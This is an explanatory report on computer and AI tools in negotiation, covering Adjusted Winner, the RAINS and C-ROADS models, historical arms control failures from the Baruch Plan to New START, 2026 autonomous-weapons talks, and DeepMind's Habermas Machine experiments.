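By 1987 the MIT Project on Modeling for Negotiation Management was working on software with four functions. Negotiators would build a simulation of the problem together, which would expose unrealistic assumptions. They would use decision trees to calculate how much a concession was worth when its result was uncertain. A program called SAM would let them try different ground rules, such as choosing the settlement with the smallest total distance from the parties' ideal outcomes. The ONDINE programs would search for settlements as a neutral third party.

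Nyhart and Samarasan still had only hypotheses, and they hoped to work with real negotiators next. The project's only work on arms control was a modelling exercise about nuclear submarines.

There were already signs that negotiators might not want such tools. Two MIT students, Clements and Sossen, interviewed people who helped plan the monitoring of oil and gas exploration on Georges Bank, off New England. Several relevant computer models existed, but the negotiators had used essentially none. They thought the models were underdeveloped and distrusted their data and hidden assumptions.

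Three years later, Samarasan (1990), in *Negotiation as Discovery and Design*, reported that no widely adopted method of resolving disputes explicitly used computers. Lawyers and mediators often knew little about them and sometimes saw them as a threat to their role. Policymakers tended to leave modelling to their technicians and, at worst, ignored any result that did not suit their strategy. Samarasan added that building a model together requires trust and shared information, while existing methods assume that the parties are adversaries. This is a problem for computer-supported negotiation because adversaries need help most.

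The negotiation scholar David Lax expected trouble with the settlement-seeking programs in particular. He predicted that negotiators would focus on working out how the program chose a settlement, then misstate their preferences to get a better one. Nyhart and Samarasan replied that an optimiser could still be worth using when a negotiation had too many issues and parties for anyone to analyse unaided.

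### Adjusted Winner

Steven Brams and Alan Taylor's Adjusted Winner method illustrates Lax's worry. Each party secretly divides 100 points among the issues according to how much it wants to get its way on each. As NYU's *Adjusted Winner* explains, a mediator or a computer can then work out the settlement, and the parties split at most one issue.

Suppose two states are negotiating over inspections, chip exports and the length of a phase-in period.

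| Issue | First state's points | Second state's points | Who wins it at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections | 60 | 30 | First |
| Chip exports | 20 | 40 | Second |
| Phase-in period | 20 | 30 | Second |

Each issue initially goes to the state that put more points on it, which gives the first state 60 points and the second 70. The second state must then concede part of what it received until the scores are equal. It starts with the issue where the ratio between the two states' valuations is smallest, because there it loses the fewest points for each point the other side gains. That issue is the phase-in period, where the ratio is 1.5 to 1, compared with 2 to 1 for chip exports. If the second state concedes a fifth of the phase-in period, both end up with 64 points.

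According to *The Adjusted Winner Procedure* (Aziz, Brânzei and colleagues, 2015), if both parties report honestly, neither would rather have the other's share, both get the same score, and no other division would make one better off without making the other worse off.

If the first state knows the second's points, it can report 40, 35 and 25 instead of its true values. It still wins inspections, but the smallest ratio is now on chip exports, and the second state has to concede 40% of that issue. Each state gets 54 points according to the reported values, but the first state's share is really worth 68 to it. It has gained 4 points by lying, and the second state has lost 10. Both would do at least as well if they swapped the concession on chip exports for an equal share of the phase-in period, but the program cannot find this improvement because it was given false preferences.

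The lie can backfire if the first state has guessed wrong. If the second state's points were 45, 29 and 26, the same false report would lose the first state inspections and leave it with about 34 points, compared with 57 for telling the truth. A state therefore benefits from accurate information about the other side, which a capable AI delegate might supply. *The Adjusted Winner Procedure* shows that when both parties report strategically, there may be no pair of reports from which neither could gain by changing its own. However, there are always pairs from which neither could gain more than a tiny amount.

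Adjusted Winner also doesn't account for reservation values. It would give each state 64 points even if both needed 70 to prefer a deal to no deal. People have used it for divorce settlements, where the property has to be divided somehow, and to analyse political disputes.

### Evidence from negotiation exercises

Gregory Kersten and colleagues in Canada put a negotiation support system called INSPIRE on the web in the 1990s. Its users, many of them students, typically negotiate a fictional sale of bicycle parts. Each privately rates the possible terms, and INSPIRE scores every offer using those ratings. After a pair agrees, INSPIRE searches for other combinations of terms that both would prefer.

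Records of people who all used the system cannot show how they would have done without it. In 1997, Arvind Rangaswamy and Richard Shell compared pairs who used a similar program with pairs who bargained face to face or by email, and found that those using the program reached better joint outcomes. Such exercises are better at measuring joint gains than at measuring whether a tool makes agreement more likely, because organisers normally write a case in which a deal is possible. The students who take part also have little reason to lie to the software, as a government might, and their deals do not need a legislature's approval.

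### RAINS and the acid rain talks

In Europe, a model influenced a treaty more directly than the seabed model had. Sulphur from power stations and factories drifted across borders and fell as acid rain, which killed fish and damaged forests. In 1985 governments agreed to cut their sulphur emissions by a uniform 30%. *How Science and Policy Combined to Combat Air Pollution Problems* (Hordijk and Amann, 2007) reports that they were planning to follow this with a uniform 60% cut.

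The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), a research institute in Austria, had been developing a model called RAINS since 1983. RAINS combined estimates of what each country emitted, what it would cost to emit less, where the wind carried the pollution, and each place's critical load, the amount of acid its soil and water could tolerate. Given an environmental target, RAINS calculated the cheapest set of national cuts that would meet it.

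An example shows why the cheapest cuts are unequal. Suppose countries A and B each emit 100 units of sulphur, and removing a unit costs €1 million in either country. Half of A's emissions fall on a region of sensitive lakes, but only a tenth of B's do. A uniform rule would require each country to cut 50 units to reduce the sulphur reaching the lakes by 30 units, at a total cost of €100 million. If A alone cut 60 units, the same reduction would cost €60 million.

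But A would then pay €10 million more than under the uniform rule, and B would pay nothing. The cheaper plan leaves both countries better off only if B compensates A in some way. RAINS minimised the cost to Europe as a whole, so it could not show governments how to share the savings. According to a history of the acid rain convention from the United Nations (2004), countries making large cuts to protect ecosystems elsewhere also got cleaner air and less damage to their own buildings, which made the cuts easier to justify.

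Negotiators also had to choose the target. No feasible policy could bring pollution below the critical load everywhere, so governments were invited to set their own targets for their own territory. This worked badly, because one country's strict target could impose large costs on its neighbours, and some governments never submitted one. Norway's delegation then suggested reducing the excess over the critical load by the same percentage everywhere, and negotiators settled on 60%. If a place could tolerate 10 units of acid a year and was receiving 30, its target would be 18. The rule treated every place alike but allowed very different cuts in each country. The model was used to calculate the cost of the rule after a diplomat had thought of it.

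The negotiators started their final talks from a RAINS scenario based on this rule, and those talks led to the Oslo Protocol of 1994. Hordijk and Amann report that in the scenario behind the protocol, 7% of ecosystems would receive more sulphur than they could tolerate, down from 30% in 1990.

Governments on both sides of the Iron Curtain had reason to trust RAINS. Scientific organisations from East and West funded its developer, IIASA, whose researchers came from many countries. During the Oslo talks, negotiators could also compare RAINS with two British models. The modellers later found that the three models differed mainly because they used different input data. For the next agreement, signed in Gothenburg in 1999, they made all the data public and reviewed it with each country separately.

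The United Nations history estimates that the Oslo Protocol saved several billion euros a year compared with uniform cuts giving the same protection. Leaders of the RAINS project helped write the chapter, and the figure compares two calculated plans, so it does not measure what governments actually saved. Sulphur emissions did fall sharply in the 1990s, but the same history attributes most of the early fall in Eastern Europe's pollution to the collapse of central planning. The Oslo Protocol also did not take effect until August 1998, according to the treaty record, the United Nations' *Protocol to the 1979 Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution* (1994).

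IIASA's *The RAINS Model* states that governments could not have negotiated the Gothenburg agreement, which covers four pollutants, without a model like RAINS. This is plausible because the agreement sets a separate limit for each country and pollutant. Governments reached simpler deals without such a model, including the 1985 sulphur agreement and the first ozone treaty (*Use of the RAINS model in acid rain negotiations in Europe*).

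*Separating Analysis from Politics* (Patt, 1999) is more critical. It found that critical loads contained many of the same uncertainties and political choices as the cost-benefit analysis they replaced, but that policymakers regarded them as more reliable and less dependent on values. Policymakers wanted to act quickly and overlooked these political choices. If Patt is right, RAINS was useful partly because governments trusted it somewhat more than they should have. That might be harmless when the result is cleaner air, but a government that discovered a hidden political choice in an arms control model would probably suspect a trick.

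### C-ROADS and the climate talks

Climate negotiators had trouble comparing countries' pledges, a more basic problem than finding the cheapest cuts. One country might promise to emit less than it did in 1990, another to emit less than it otherwise would have, and a third to emit less for each dollar of economic output. At a 2009 meeting in Bonn, delegates complained that they could not make sense of the proposals.

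C-ROADS, a climate model that runs on a laptop in about a second, translates countries' emissions pledges into a common form. *Management flight simulators to support climate negotiations* (Sterman, Fiddaman and colleagues, 2013) describes how a user enters each country's emissions and sees the effect on global temperature and sea level. The US State Department used the model to analyse other countries' proposals, and researchers at Tsinghua University in China adapted it to model Chinese provinces. The United Nations Environment Programme included its results in two assessments of the gap between what countries had promised and what was needed.

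Governments had agreed to limit warming to 2°C, but C-ROADS projected 4.5°C by 2100 under the pledges that countries had confirmed by December 2011, assuming they held emissions steady afterwards. Without the pledges, in a scenario with heavy use of fossil fuels, it projected 5.0°C. The exact temperatures depend on these assumptions. The current *C-ROADS Technical Reference* (Siegel, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) describes the model as a tool for understanding the effects of national commitments, not for making predictions.

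*Climate simulator plays role in COP15* (2010), an article in the student newspaper The Dartmouth, credits C-ROADS with a "key role" at the 2009 Copenhagen summit. It reports that the model supplied negotiators with real-time analysis, which is not evidence that any government changed its pledge. C-ROADS gave American and Chinese analysts a common way to measure the problem, but the pledges remained voluntary and much too small.

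Unlike RAINS, C-ROADS leaves out the cost of cutting emissions and the damage from climate change. Sterman and colleagues explain that these figures are uncertain and contentious, and that negotiators liked being able to enter any pledge they chose. Leaving out the figures probably made C-ROADS easier for rivals to share. It also meant the model could not identify a deal that each government would prefer to no deal, because that requires estimates of what a cut would cost each country and what that country would get in return.

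### Language models in climate diplomacy

In July 2025, climate negotiators from nine African countries tried an AI tool in Bonn. It interviewed them, suggested questions, pointed out overlooked perspectives and combined their answers to help them set priorities and find common ground. The startup ComplexChaos ran the project with the Centre for Multilateral Negotiations. ComplexChaos's founders described the results in the World Economic Forum's *How AI helps diplomats scale inclusion in global climate negotiations*.

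In feedback after the sessions, 91% of participants reported insights they would otherwise have missed. The founders also report that empathy rose by 35% and coordination took 60% less time. They do not give the number of participants or describe a comparison group, so it is impossible to tell how much of this came from the AI and how much from a well-organised meeting. The figures all concern preparation and none measures a negotiation outcome, though an OpenAI manager quoted in the article claims that the approach improves outcomes.

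The pilot shows that some diplomats will use a language model for real preparatory work, but their countries were looking for common priorities, which is easier than bargaining with a rival. The founders argue that diplomacy now suffers more from "misalignment" than from disagreement. That may be true of a climate summit with more than 120 agenda items and 100,000 pages of documents, but the United States and China could still disagree about AI even if they understood each other's positions perfectly.

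### Why arms control is different

Environmental models depend on governments sharing data. A government loses little by publishing the sulphur emissions of its power stations, and IIASA could put its inputs online for anyone to check. A comparable model of a military balance would need data on how many weapons each side has, how well they work and where they are. Rivals could each run such a model in private, but they could not easily build one together without revealing the same secrets they are protecting when they resist inspections.

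Pollution models and nuclear deterrence models also have to predict different things. A pollution model predicts where the wind will carry sulphur, which doesn't depend on any government's intentions. A deterrence model has to predict what a government would do with its missiles, and the other side has to guess at that. A country that cuts its sulphur emissions while its neighbour cheats has wasted money and still has acid lakes, but it is no easier to invade. Governments can therefore accept a moderately wrong pollution model more safely than a moderately wrong deterrence model.

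The number of parties also matters. The European version of RAINS covered 43 countries, whose emissions affected one another in ways no diplomat could work out unaided. Two nuclear powers negotiating over a few types of weapon, by contrast, can rely on their own analysts for much of the calculation.

Engineers could estimate how a ceiling on the computing power used for frontier AI would affect each country's companies, much as the RAINS model of acid rain estimated the cost of cleaner power stations. But the most important data would be secret, and scientists have not agreed on a level of computing power below which serious harm is unlikely, the equivalent of a critical load for pollution. Governments would have to choose that level before an assistant could calculate the cheapest way to stay under it.

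## Why arms control negotiations stalled or failed

Arms control negotiators have mostly worked without shared models, and researchers can now use declassified documents to see why their talks stalled or failed. Perhaps a workable deal existed but nobody thought of it. Or the obstacle may have been one familiar from bargaining theory: private information, commitment, inspection, domestic politics, or a lack of any terms that all sides would accept.

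Most failures had more than one cause, so we classify each by the obstacle whose removal would most likely have let the deal go through.

### Who would go first: the Baruch Plan

In June 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, and it had very few. Bernard Baruch, its delegate to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would control dangerous nuclear work in every country and send inspectors to check. The United States would give up its bombs only once the authority was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. According to Nuremberg.media's *Andrei Gromyko Proposes Banning Nuclear Weapons on Behalf of the USSR* (2021), states would first ban atomic weapons and destroy them all within three months, then work out the controls later.

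Each plan put most of the early risk on the other side. Baruch's plan would have let inspectors map Soviet mines and laboratories while the United States still had its bombs. Gromyko's would have required the United States to give up its bombs before it could check whether the Soviet Union was building any. An AI assistant could have suggested smaller steps, such as destroying a fifth of the bombs each time inspectors gained access to another fifth of the Soviet nuclear industry. But the United States would still have had an advantage, because its scientists knew how to build a bomb and the Soviet Union would have agreed to stop before learning how.

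The two governments also disagreed about how to punish violations. An earlier American draft, the Acheson-Lilienthal plan, deliberately left out enforcement to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union. According to OSTI, the US energy department's information office, Baruch added "immediate and certain" penalties that no member of the Security Council could veto. The United States could probably have dropped this demand without losing much, because punishing a great power would have meant war under any voting rules. The commission adopted the plan by ten votes to none in December 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Kihss (1946), in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, reported that Gromyko was still objecting to the loss of the veto.

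The main rival explanation is that no terms would have worked. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) argues that Stalin was close to having a bomb and would not accept any plan that might lock in the American advantage, even briefly. It adds that Truman and Baruch would not compromise either. Soviet documents in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think a deal was possible or desirable. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) likewise describes support for international control in those years as sometimes cynical.

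The failure still seems better described as a commitment problem, since each side said it objected to relying on the other during the transition. But if the Carnegie Endowment is right that the Soviets expected the Americans to refuse their proposal, an AI assistant that built its score sheets from the speeches of 1946 would have treated propaganda as real preferences.

### Seven inspections or three: the test ban

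The gap looked much smaller in the talks on banning all nuclear tests. Instruments could detect explosions in the atmosphere from far away, but a small underground test looked much like an earthquake, so the United States wanted to send inspectors to some of the suspicious sites. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) traces most of the offers through declassified American documents. The last two American figures come from press reports of the time, *Towards a Test Ban* (The Harvard Crimson) and *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban* (Papers Past).

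| Date | Yearly inspections the United States wanted | Yearly inspections the Soviet Union offered |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| 1961 | as few as 12 | 3, then none |
| Late 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| March 1963 | 7 | 3 |
| April 1963 | 30 spread over seven years, or about 4 a year | 2 or 3, with a hint that even this might go |

President Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five inspections a year, so the two sides were perhaps two apart. The original American figure of 20 came from a plan to sample a fifth of the unidentified events on Soviet territory, which implies about 100 events a year. To see how much those two inspections mattered, suppose that ten of the events were secret tests and that inspectors picked sites at random. Their chance of visiting at least one test would be as follows:

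| Inspections a year | If there are 100 unidentified events | If there are 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27% | 50% |
| 7 | 53% | 81% |
| 20 | 90% | over 99% |

The US Air Force office that tracked foreign tests relied on estimates of small Soviet earthquakes that were "too high by a significant factor", as Burr and Montford report. Soviet delegates rightly challenged the numbers, but the work was so secret that it took several years for anyone to find the mistake. The error mattered because three inspections among 50 seismic events would deter a cheat almost as well as seven among 100. An overestimate by a factor of two would therefore have mattered about as much as the difference between seven inspections and three.

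Inspectors would not really have chosen events at random, either. In 1959 American officials heard that the statistician John Tukey was working on how to pick the most suspicious events, and that intelligence could improve the choice. A modern AI assistant could do this analysis well, and it might have shown both sides that fewer inspections would be enough.

A mediator might also have prevented a misunderstanding about the number of inspections. In December 1962, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, dropped his opposition to inspections in a letter to Kennedy. The Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* treats this as a Soviet initiative, but Khrushchev believed that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had already told a Soviet official that two to four inspections would be enough. Khrushchev later complained that he had persuaded his colleagues on that basis. Dean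 denied it. In his account, in the U.S. State Department's *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*, the Soviet official asked about two or three inspections. A mediator with both sides' figures in writing would have caught the discrepancy within a day.

It is much less certain that correcting these mistakes would have produced a treaty. The April 1963 proposal was the kind of inventive term an assistant might suggest, and it brought the yearly average close to the Soviet figure, but Khrushchev did not accept it. He wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". This is the transparency-security trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe. For a government worried about exposing weakness, the problem is what inspectors would learn, not the addition of a fourth inspection. The Soviet Union had taken only two weeks to reject Eisenhower's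 1955 offer of mutual surveillance flights, according to CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023).

American politics is the main rival explanation. The U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* notes that Kennedy's own officials disagreed about how many inspections they needed. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to continue testing to keep American weapons superior, and their opposition would have defeated a treaty in the Senate. Even if Kennedy had agreed to five inspections, he might have lost the vote.

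The negotiators broke the deadlock by leaving out underground tests. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains that this removed the need for inspectors. The treaty of August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and the Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19. The United States had already raised the idea in 1959, 1961 and 1962, including in one of two proposals that the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, dates to August 1962. But Khrushchev turned it down until the late spring of 1963. By then he had been through the Cuban missile crisis, was quarrelling openly with China and had heard a conciliatory speech from Kennedy.

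The partial ban was verifiable but left out underground tests. It reduced radioactive fallout, yet Burr and Montford conclude that it helped the superpowers develop weapons by making underground tests routine.

### Two packages that leaders refused

Negotiators worked out a complete package deal in the summer of 1982, during talks on medium-range missiles in Europe. The Soviet Union had deployed the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads. The United States planned to deploy 572 missiles, including 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles. It offered to cancel them all if the Soviet Union scrapped its own. TIME magazine called this "zero option" nonnegotiable, because Moscow would have given up real missiles in return for the cancellation of American ones that did not exist yet.

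During a walk in the woods outside Geneva, Paul Nitze, the chief American negotiator, and his Soviet counterpart, Yuli Kvitsinsky, worked out a compromise. Each side would have 75 launchers in Europe. The Soviet launchers would carry 225 warheads and the American ones 300, but the American missiles would all be slow cruise missiles, with no Pershings. The Soviet Union would also freeze its SS-20s in Asia at 90. The trade made sense because Moscow particularly feared the Pershing, which could arrive within minutes and which Mikhail Gorbachev later compared to a gun pressed to the temple.

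Washington and Moscow both rejected the plan. Edward Rowny, who led the parallel American talks on long-range weapons, recalls in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs* that Moscow rejected it first, to his great relief. He thought the United States would never have got a satisfactory treaty if it had given up the Pershing missile.

Events supported him, at least on the terms. The United States deployed its missiles, the Soviet Union walked out, and talks did not resume until March 1985. In 1987 the two governments agreed to scrap the whole class, 846 American missiles and 1,846 Soviet ones. The proposal had looked absurd in 1981, but the Soviet Union's reservation value had since changed. *Paul Nitze and a Walk in the Woods* (2016), from ADST, an American association that records diplomats' memories, credits NATO's unity, Gorbachev's rise and a Soviet decision that losing the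 SS-20s was better than facing the Pershings.

In 1982, both governments apparently expected to do better by waiting, so no terms were acceptable to both at the time. The main rival explanation is that Washington was divided. *America's Cold Warrior*, a biography of Nitze, places him between people who wanted a nuclear freeze and Reagan supporters who wanted to surpass the Soviet Union in every category (in the chapter *A Walk in the Woods, 1981–1984*). A president closer to Nitze might have accepted the terms, but that would not have changed Moscow's position.

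A second informal exchange in late 1983 went worse. According to TIME's *A Soviet Walkout*, Nitze received instructions on 16 November to reject a Soviet offer. The next day, Soviet ambassadors told several European governments that Nitze himself had proposed the deal, under which NATO would cancel its entire deployment if the Soviet Union cut its SS-20s in Europe to 120. Negotiators who try out ideas in private run the risk that the other side will misrepresent who proposed them. A neutral mediator would have an advantage because neither government could plausibly present the mediator's package as the other side's concession.

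Reagan and Gorbachev came close to a far larger deal at Reykjavik in October 1986. They agreed to halve their long-range weapons within five years, to 1,600 missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads each, and then discussed eliminating nuclear weapons altogether. But Gorbachev insisted that the United States confine research on the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's planned missile shield, to the laboratory for ten years. Reagan refused, writing in his diary that "the price was high but I wouldn't sell" (quoted in Klein).

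Different wording might have helped more here than in the other five cases. The leaders had little time to define "laboratory", and an assistant could have drafted a list of permitted and forbidden experiments overnight. Politburo notes published by the National Security Archive, a research group that collects declassified documents, show that Gorbachev had largely accepted Reagan's formula for SDI research by 30 October, but by then the White House was about to face a major scandal. In *It's Laboratory or Goodbye*, published by the Potomac Institute, SDI's first chief scientist, Gerold Yonas, also blames misunderstandings and missed opportunities.

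The Americans had prepared badly too. The Arms Control Association's *Reykjavik* reports that their briefing papers contained no hint of what Gorbachev would propose, and that Secretary of State George Shultz told Reagan the Soviets were using the American script. Better predictions of Soviet positions would have helped, but it is hard to say whether an AI system given the same cables would have predicted proposals that broke so sharply with earlier Soviet policy.

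Even if the two sides had agreed on the word "laboratory", they would have faced a harder problem. Gorbachev feared that the United States would build a shield after he had given up the missiles that could overwhelm it, and Reagan wanted the shield as insurance in case the Soviet Union cheated. History News Network's *Previously Secret U.S. and Soviet Documents on the 1986 Reagan-Gorbachev Summit* concludes that the agreement needed "an exceptional level of trust" that neither side had. Commitment was therefore the more likely obstacle. The American military also opposed giving up ballistic missiles and produced huge estimates of the cost of replacing them with conventional forces. Neither leader could know the value of the shield, which was never built.

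### Two finished texts that Washington did not accept

In June 1979 Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II, a treaty that limited each side to 2,400 long-range missile launchers and bombers, later falling to 2,250. The Soviet Union would have had to remove about 250, and the United States hardly any. The treaty needed 67 votes in the Senate. Paul Nitze, who had supported the first SALT agreement, campaigned against this one, and critics complained that it let the Soviet Union keep 308 very large missiles that the United States could not match. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December, Carter asked the Senate in January to postpone the vote, and it never took place.

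Domestic politics is the obvious explanation for why SALT II was never ratified, although the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan caused much of the opposition. The main rival explanation is verification. Some senators already doubted that the United States could verify the limits, because it had just lost listening posts near Soviet missile ranges in the Iranian revolution. Yet both governments said they would respect the limits anyway and broadly did so until 1986, when Reagan abandoned them, so the treaty's terms were probably not the problem. A better model of the Senate might have led Carter to ask for a vote sooner or to expect trouble, but it could not have predicted the invasion.

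Another finished text failed in 2001. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons but provides no inspectors, and governments had spent more than six years negotiating a protocol to add inspections. The chairman's draft, about 210 pages long, would have required governments to declare certain laboratories and factories, and would have allowed routine visits to some of them and investigations of suspected violations.

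In July 2001 the American ambassador, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that the United States could not support the text even with changes. The United States thought the proposed visits would put biodefence work and companies' trade secrets at risk without catching a determined cheat. The same trade-off had troubled Khrushchev, though this time the United States was the country reluctant to host visits. The trade-off is especially severe in biology because a vaccine plant can look much like a weapons plant and a small team can remove the evidence quickly.

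Resistance to inspection seems to explain the failure better than the new Bush administration's dislike of multilateral treaties, which many observers blamed. That dislike surely contributed, but officials under Clinton had also resisted random visits. An AI assistant might have found a better rule for visits, but a government that has ruled out the text "even with changes" is unlikely to read one.

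### What blocked each deal

| Negotiation | Main obstacle | Main rival explanation | What a better search might have added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Commitment | No acceptable terms | Smaller steps, and no fight over the veto |
| Comprehensive test ban, 1962–63 | Inspection | Domestic politics | Fewer but better-chosen inspections |
| Walk in the woods, 1982 | No acceptable terms at the time | Domestic politics | Very little, since the package existed |
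| Reykjavik, 1986 | Commitment | Undiscovered terms | A definition of permitted research |
| SALT II, 1979–80 | Domestic politics | Inspection | Very little, since the treaty existed |
| Biological weapons protocol, 2001 | Inspection | Domestic politics | Possibly a different visiting rule |

None of the six negotiations failed mainly because nobody had thought of terms the parties would accept. Private information was only a contributing cause, most clearly in the case of the miscounted earthquakes. These cases can't support a percentage estimate for failures in general, because they are all famous, have good archives and involve the United States, and five of the six concern nuclear weapons. Even six cases drawn at random would prove little. If as many as 39% of all failures came from a lack of ideas, a random six would still contain no such failure about 5% of the time.

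The historical record is also biased against finding undiscovered terms. Archives contain many proposals that one side made and the other refused, but little about terms that nobody thought of. A historian can therefore see that Moscow rejected seven inspections more easily than what both governments overlooked. The classifications are open to argument as well, particularly for Reykjavik, where someone who gives more weight to the notes of 30 October could reasonably put undiscovered terms first.

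### Rules that made treaties possible

Successful treaties show more clearly what clever terms can do. Satellites could count missile silos but could not see how many warheads each missile carried. SALT II's negotiators therefore agreed that if either side had ever tested a type of missile with multiple warheads, every missile of that type would count as having them. The rule overstated some forces, but each side could check it from space.

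A similar rule settled a dispute in negotiations for the 1991 START treaty. Rowny recalls that the Soviets wanted each weapon on a bomber to count the same as a missile warhead. The Americans refused, because their bombers needed many weapons to get through heavy air defences. At Reykjavik, officials agreed to count a bomber that carried only bombs and short-range missiles as a single warhead. With 16 bombs on each plane, a fleet of 100 bombers would count as 100 of the 6,000 permitted warheads instead of 1,600.

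The rule worked because the two kinds of weapon pose different dangers. Bombers take hours to arrive, so they are poorly suited to a surprise attack, which both sides feared most. The United States kept a force it valued highly, and the Soviet Union gave up less safety than the raw count suggests. Both sides gained from the rule, which came out of a summit that otherwise failed.

Inspection design mattered in the 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles. Besides the factory sensor, the treaty allowed up to 20 short-notice inspections a year at first, the same number the Soviet Union had rejected in 1960. The National Security Archive (2019) reports that proposals for even more intrusive inspections came mostly from the Soviet side during the talks. The Soviet position changed because Gorbachev wanted a deal and was less afraid of inspectors; no drafting technique explains a reversal of that size.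 Once the Soviet position had changed, good design determined how much the two sides could agree on.

### The end of New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. It capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads, counting each bomber as one warhead. It also allowed up to 18 inspections a year, though these stopped well before the treaty expired.

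Acceptable text was easy to find, because the United States and Russia had lived with New START's limits for years. Mamrov (2026), in *Гатилов*, a report for the Russian state news site Vesti, repeats President Putin's offer to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did too. Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) (roughly, "How America's 'better' became the enemy of the good") reports that Washington preferred to seek an improved agreement that included China. Both accounts are Russian and, as one would expect, blame the United States, but American reports also say President Trump wanted a "new, improved and modernized" deal. Soon after the treaty expired, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, described a reported handshake agreement to do nothing drastic for six months, with little agreement about what should follow.

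Adding China makes an agreement much harder to find. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) puts China's arsenal at more than 600 warheads and the American and Russian stockpiles at more than 5,000 each. An equal ceiling of 5,000 would let China expand its arsenal about eightfold, while one of 600 would require the United States and Russia to scrap almost nine-tenths of theirs. A freeze would leave China permanently far behind. According to Trump, China replied by asking the United States to give up 2,000 weapons first, which would still leave the American stockpile about five times the size of China's. An AI assistant could generate any number of ratios and timetables between these points, but it is not clear that any of them is in a zone of possible agreement.

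Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen in November 2026 and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no timetable and announced no arms control talks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) identifies a possible shift in China's position, because Xi did not repeat its usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it will negotiate. If that omission was deliberate, it could matter more than any new formula for counting warheads.

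### One word in Geneva

Two days after the Shenzhen meeting, governments in Geneva agreed to start drafting rules on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets with little or no human control. They were meeting under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) reported that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed 25 days of treaty negotiations in 2027. About 100 countries wanted binding rules. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them (The News International, *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years*, 2026).

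Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, followed the wording as it changed:

- Early in the week, a clear majority backed a plan to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028.
- By Friday afternoon the text proposed a "framework protocol", a term that hardly anyone understood.
- That night it became a protocol again, then an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements.
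- At about two in the morning, states would "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
- By half past three they would "elaborate" an instrument, and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

Russia's chief delegate reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to agree to negotiations of any kind. Some delegates suspected that this was a move in a two-level game, in which a negotiator cites constraints at home to win concessions abroad. If so, it worked, since the majority kept making concessions and Russia and the United States each kept a veto over whatever comes next.

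Brazil's ambassador gave a different explanation in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), saying that technology moves faster than diplomacy and that diplomats are very slow. An AI drafting assistant told to find wording that every delegation would accept could have produced Saturday's text five days earlier, but the rules on autonomous weapons would have been no stronger. Agreement is a poor target for such a system unless the parties also specify the minimum that the agreement must achieve.

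The countries that want binding rules could negotiate elsewhere, without a consensus rule. Supporters of a ban on landmines did that in 1997 and got their treaty within about a year, but the United States, Russia and China never joined it.

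## Experiments with AI mediators and negotiators

Experimenters can run the same negotiation many times with and without AI. This helps them estimate how a failed negotiation would have gone with a better search for terms, which history can't show. They often assign the parties' preferences too, so they can calculate the best possible deal and measure how far short the negotiators fell.

### The Habermas Machine

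The best-known AI mediator is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, which takes its name from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it in experiments with 5,734 people in the UK. Groups of about five discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each question took about 15 minutes:

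1. Each person privately wrote a short opinion.
2. A language model drafted many possible group statements from those opinions.
3. A second model predicted how each person would rank the drafts, and the system held a simulated election using the predicted rankings.
4. The participants ranked the leading drafts themselves, then privately criticised the winner.
5. The system repeated the drafting and the election with the criticisms added, and participants chose between the old winner and the new one.

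According to a follow-up essay, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, the simulated election contributed most to producing statements people endorsed. This suggests that predicting what each party will accept matters more for a bargaining assistant than drafting fluently.

To compare the machine with people, the researchers randomly chose one member of each of 75 groups to mediate. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56% of the time. The human mediators had training and could earn a bonus, but they were not professionals, and this comparison had no round of criticism. Criticism did help in the three main sets of experiments, where people preferred the revised statement 64% to 68% of the time. They also ranked revisions that used their criticisms above revisions that ignored them, so they were not simply favouring the latest statement.

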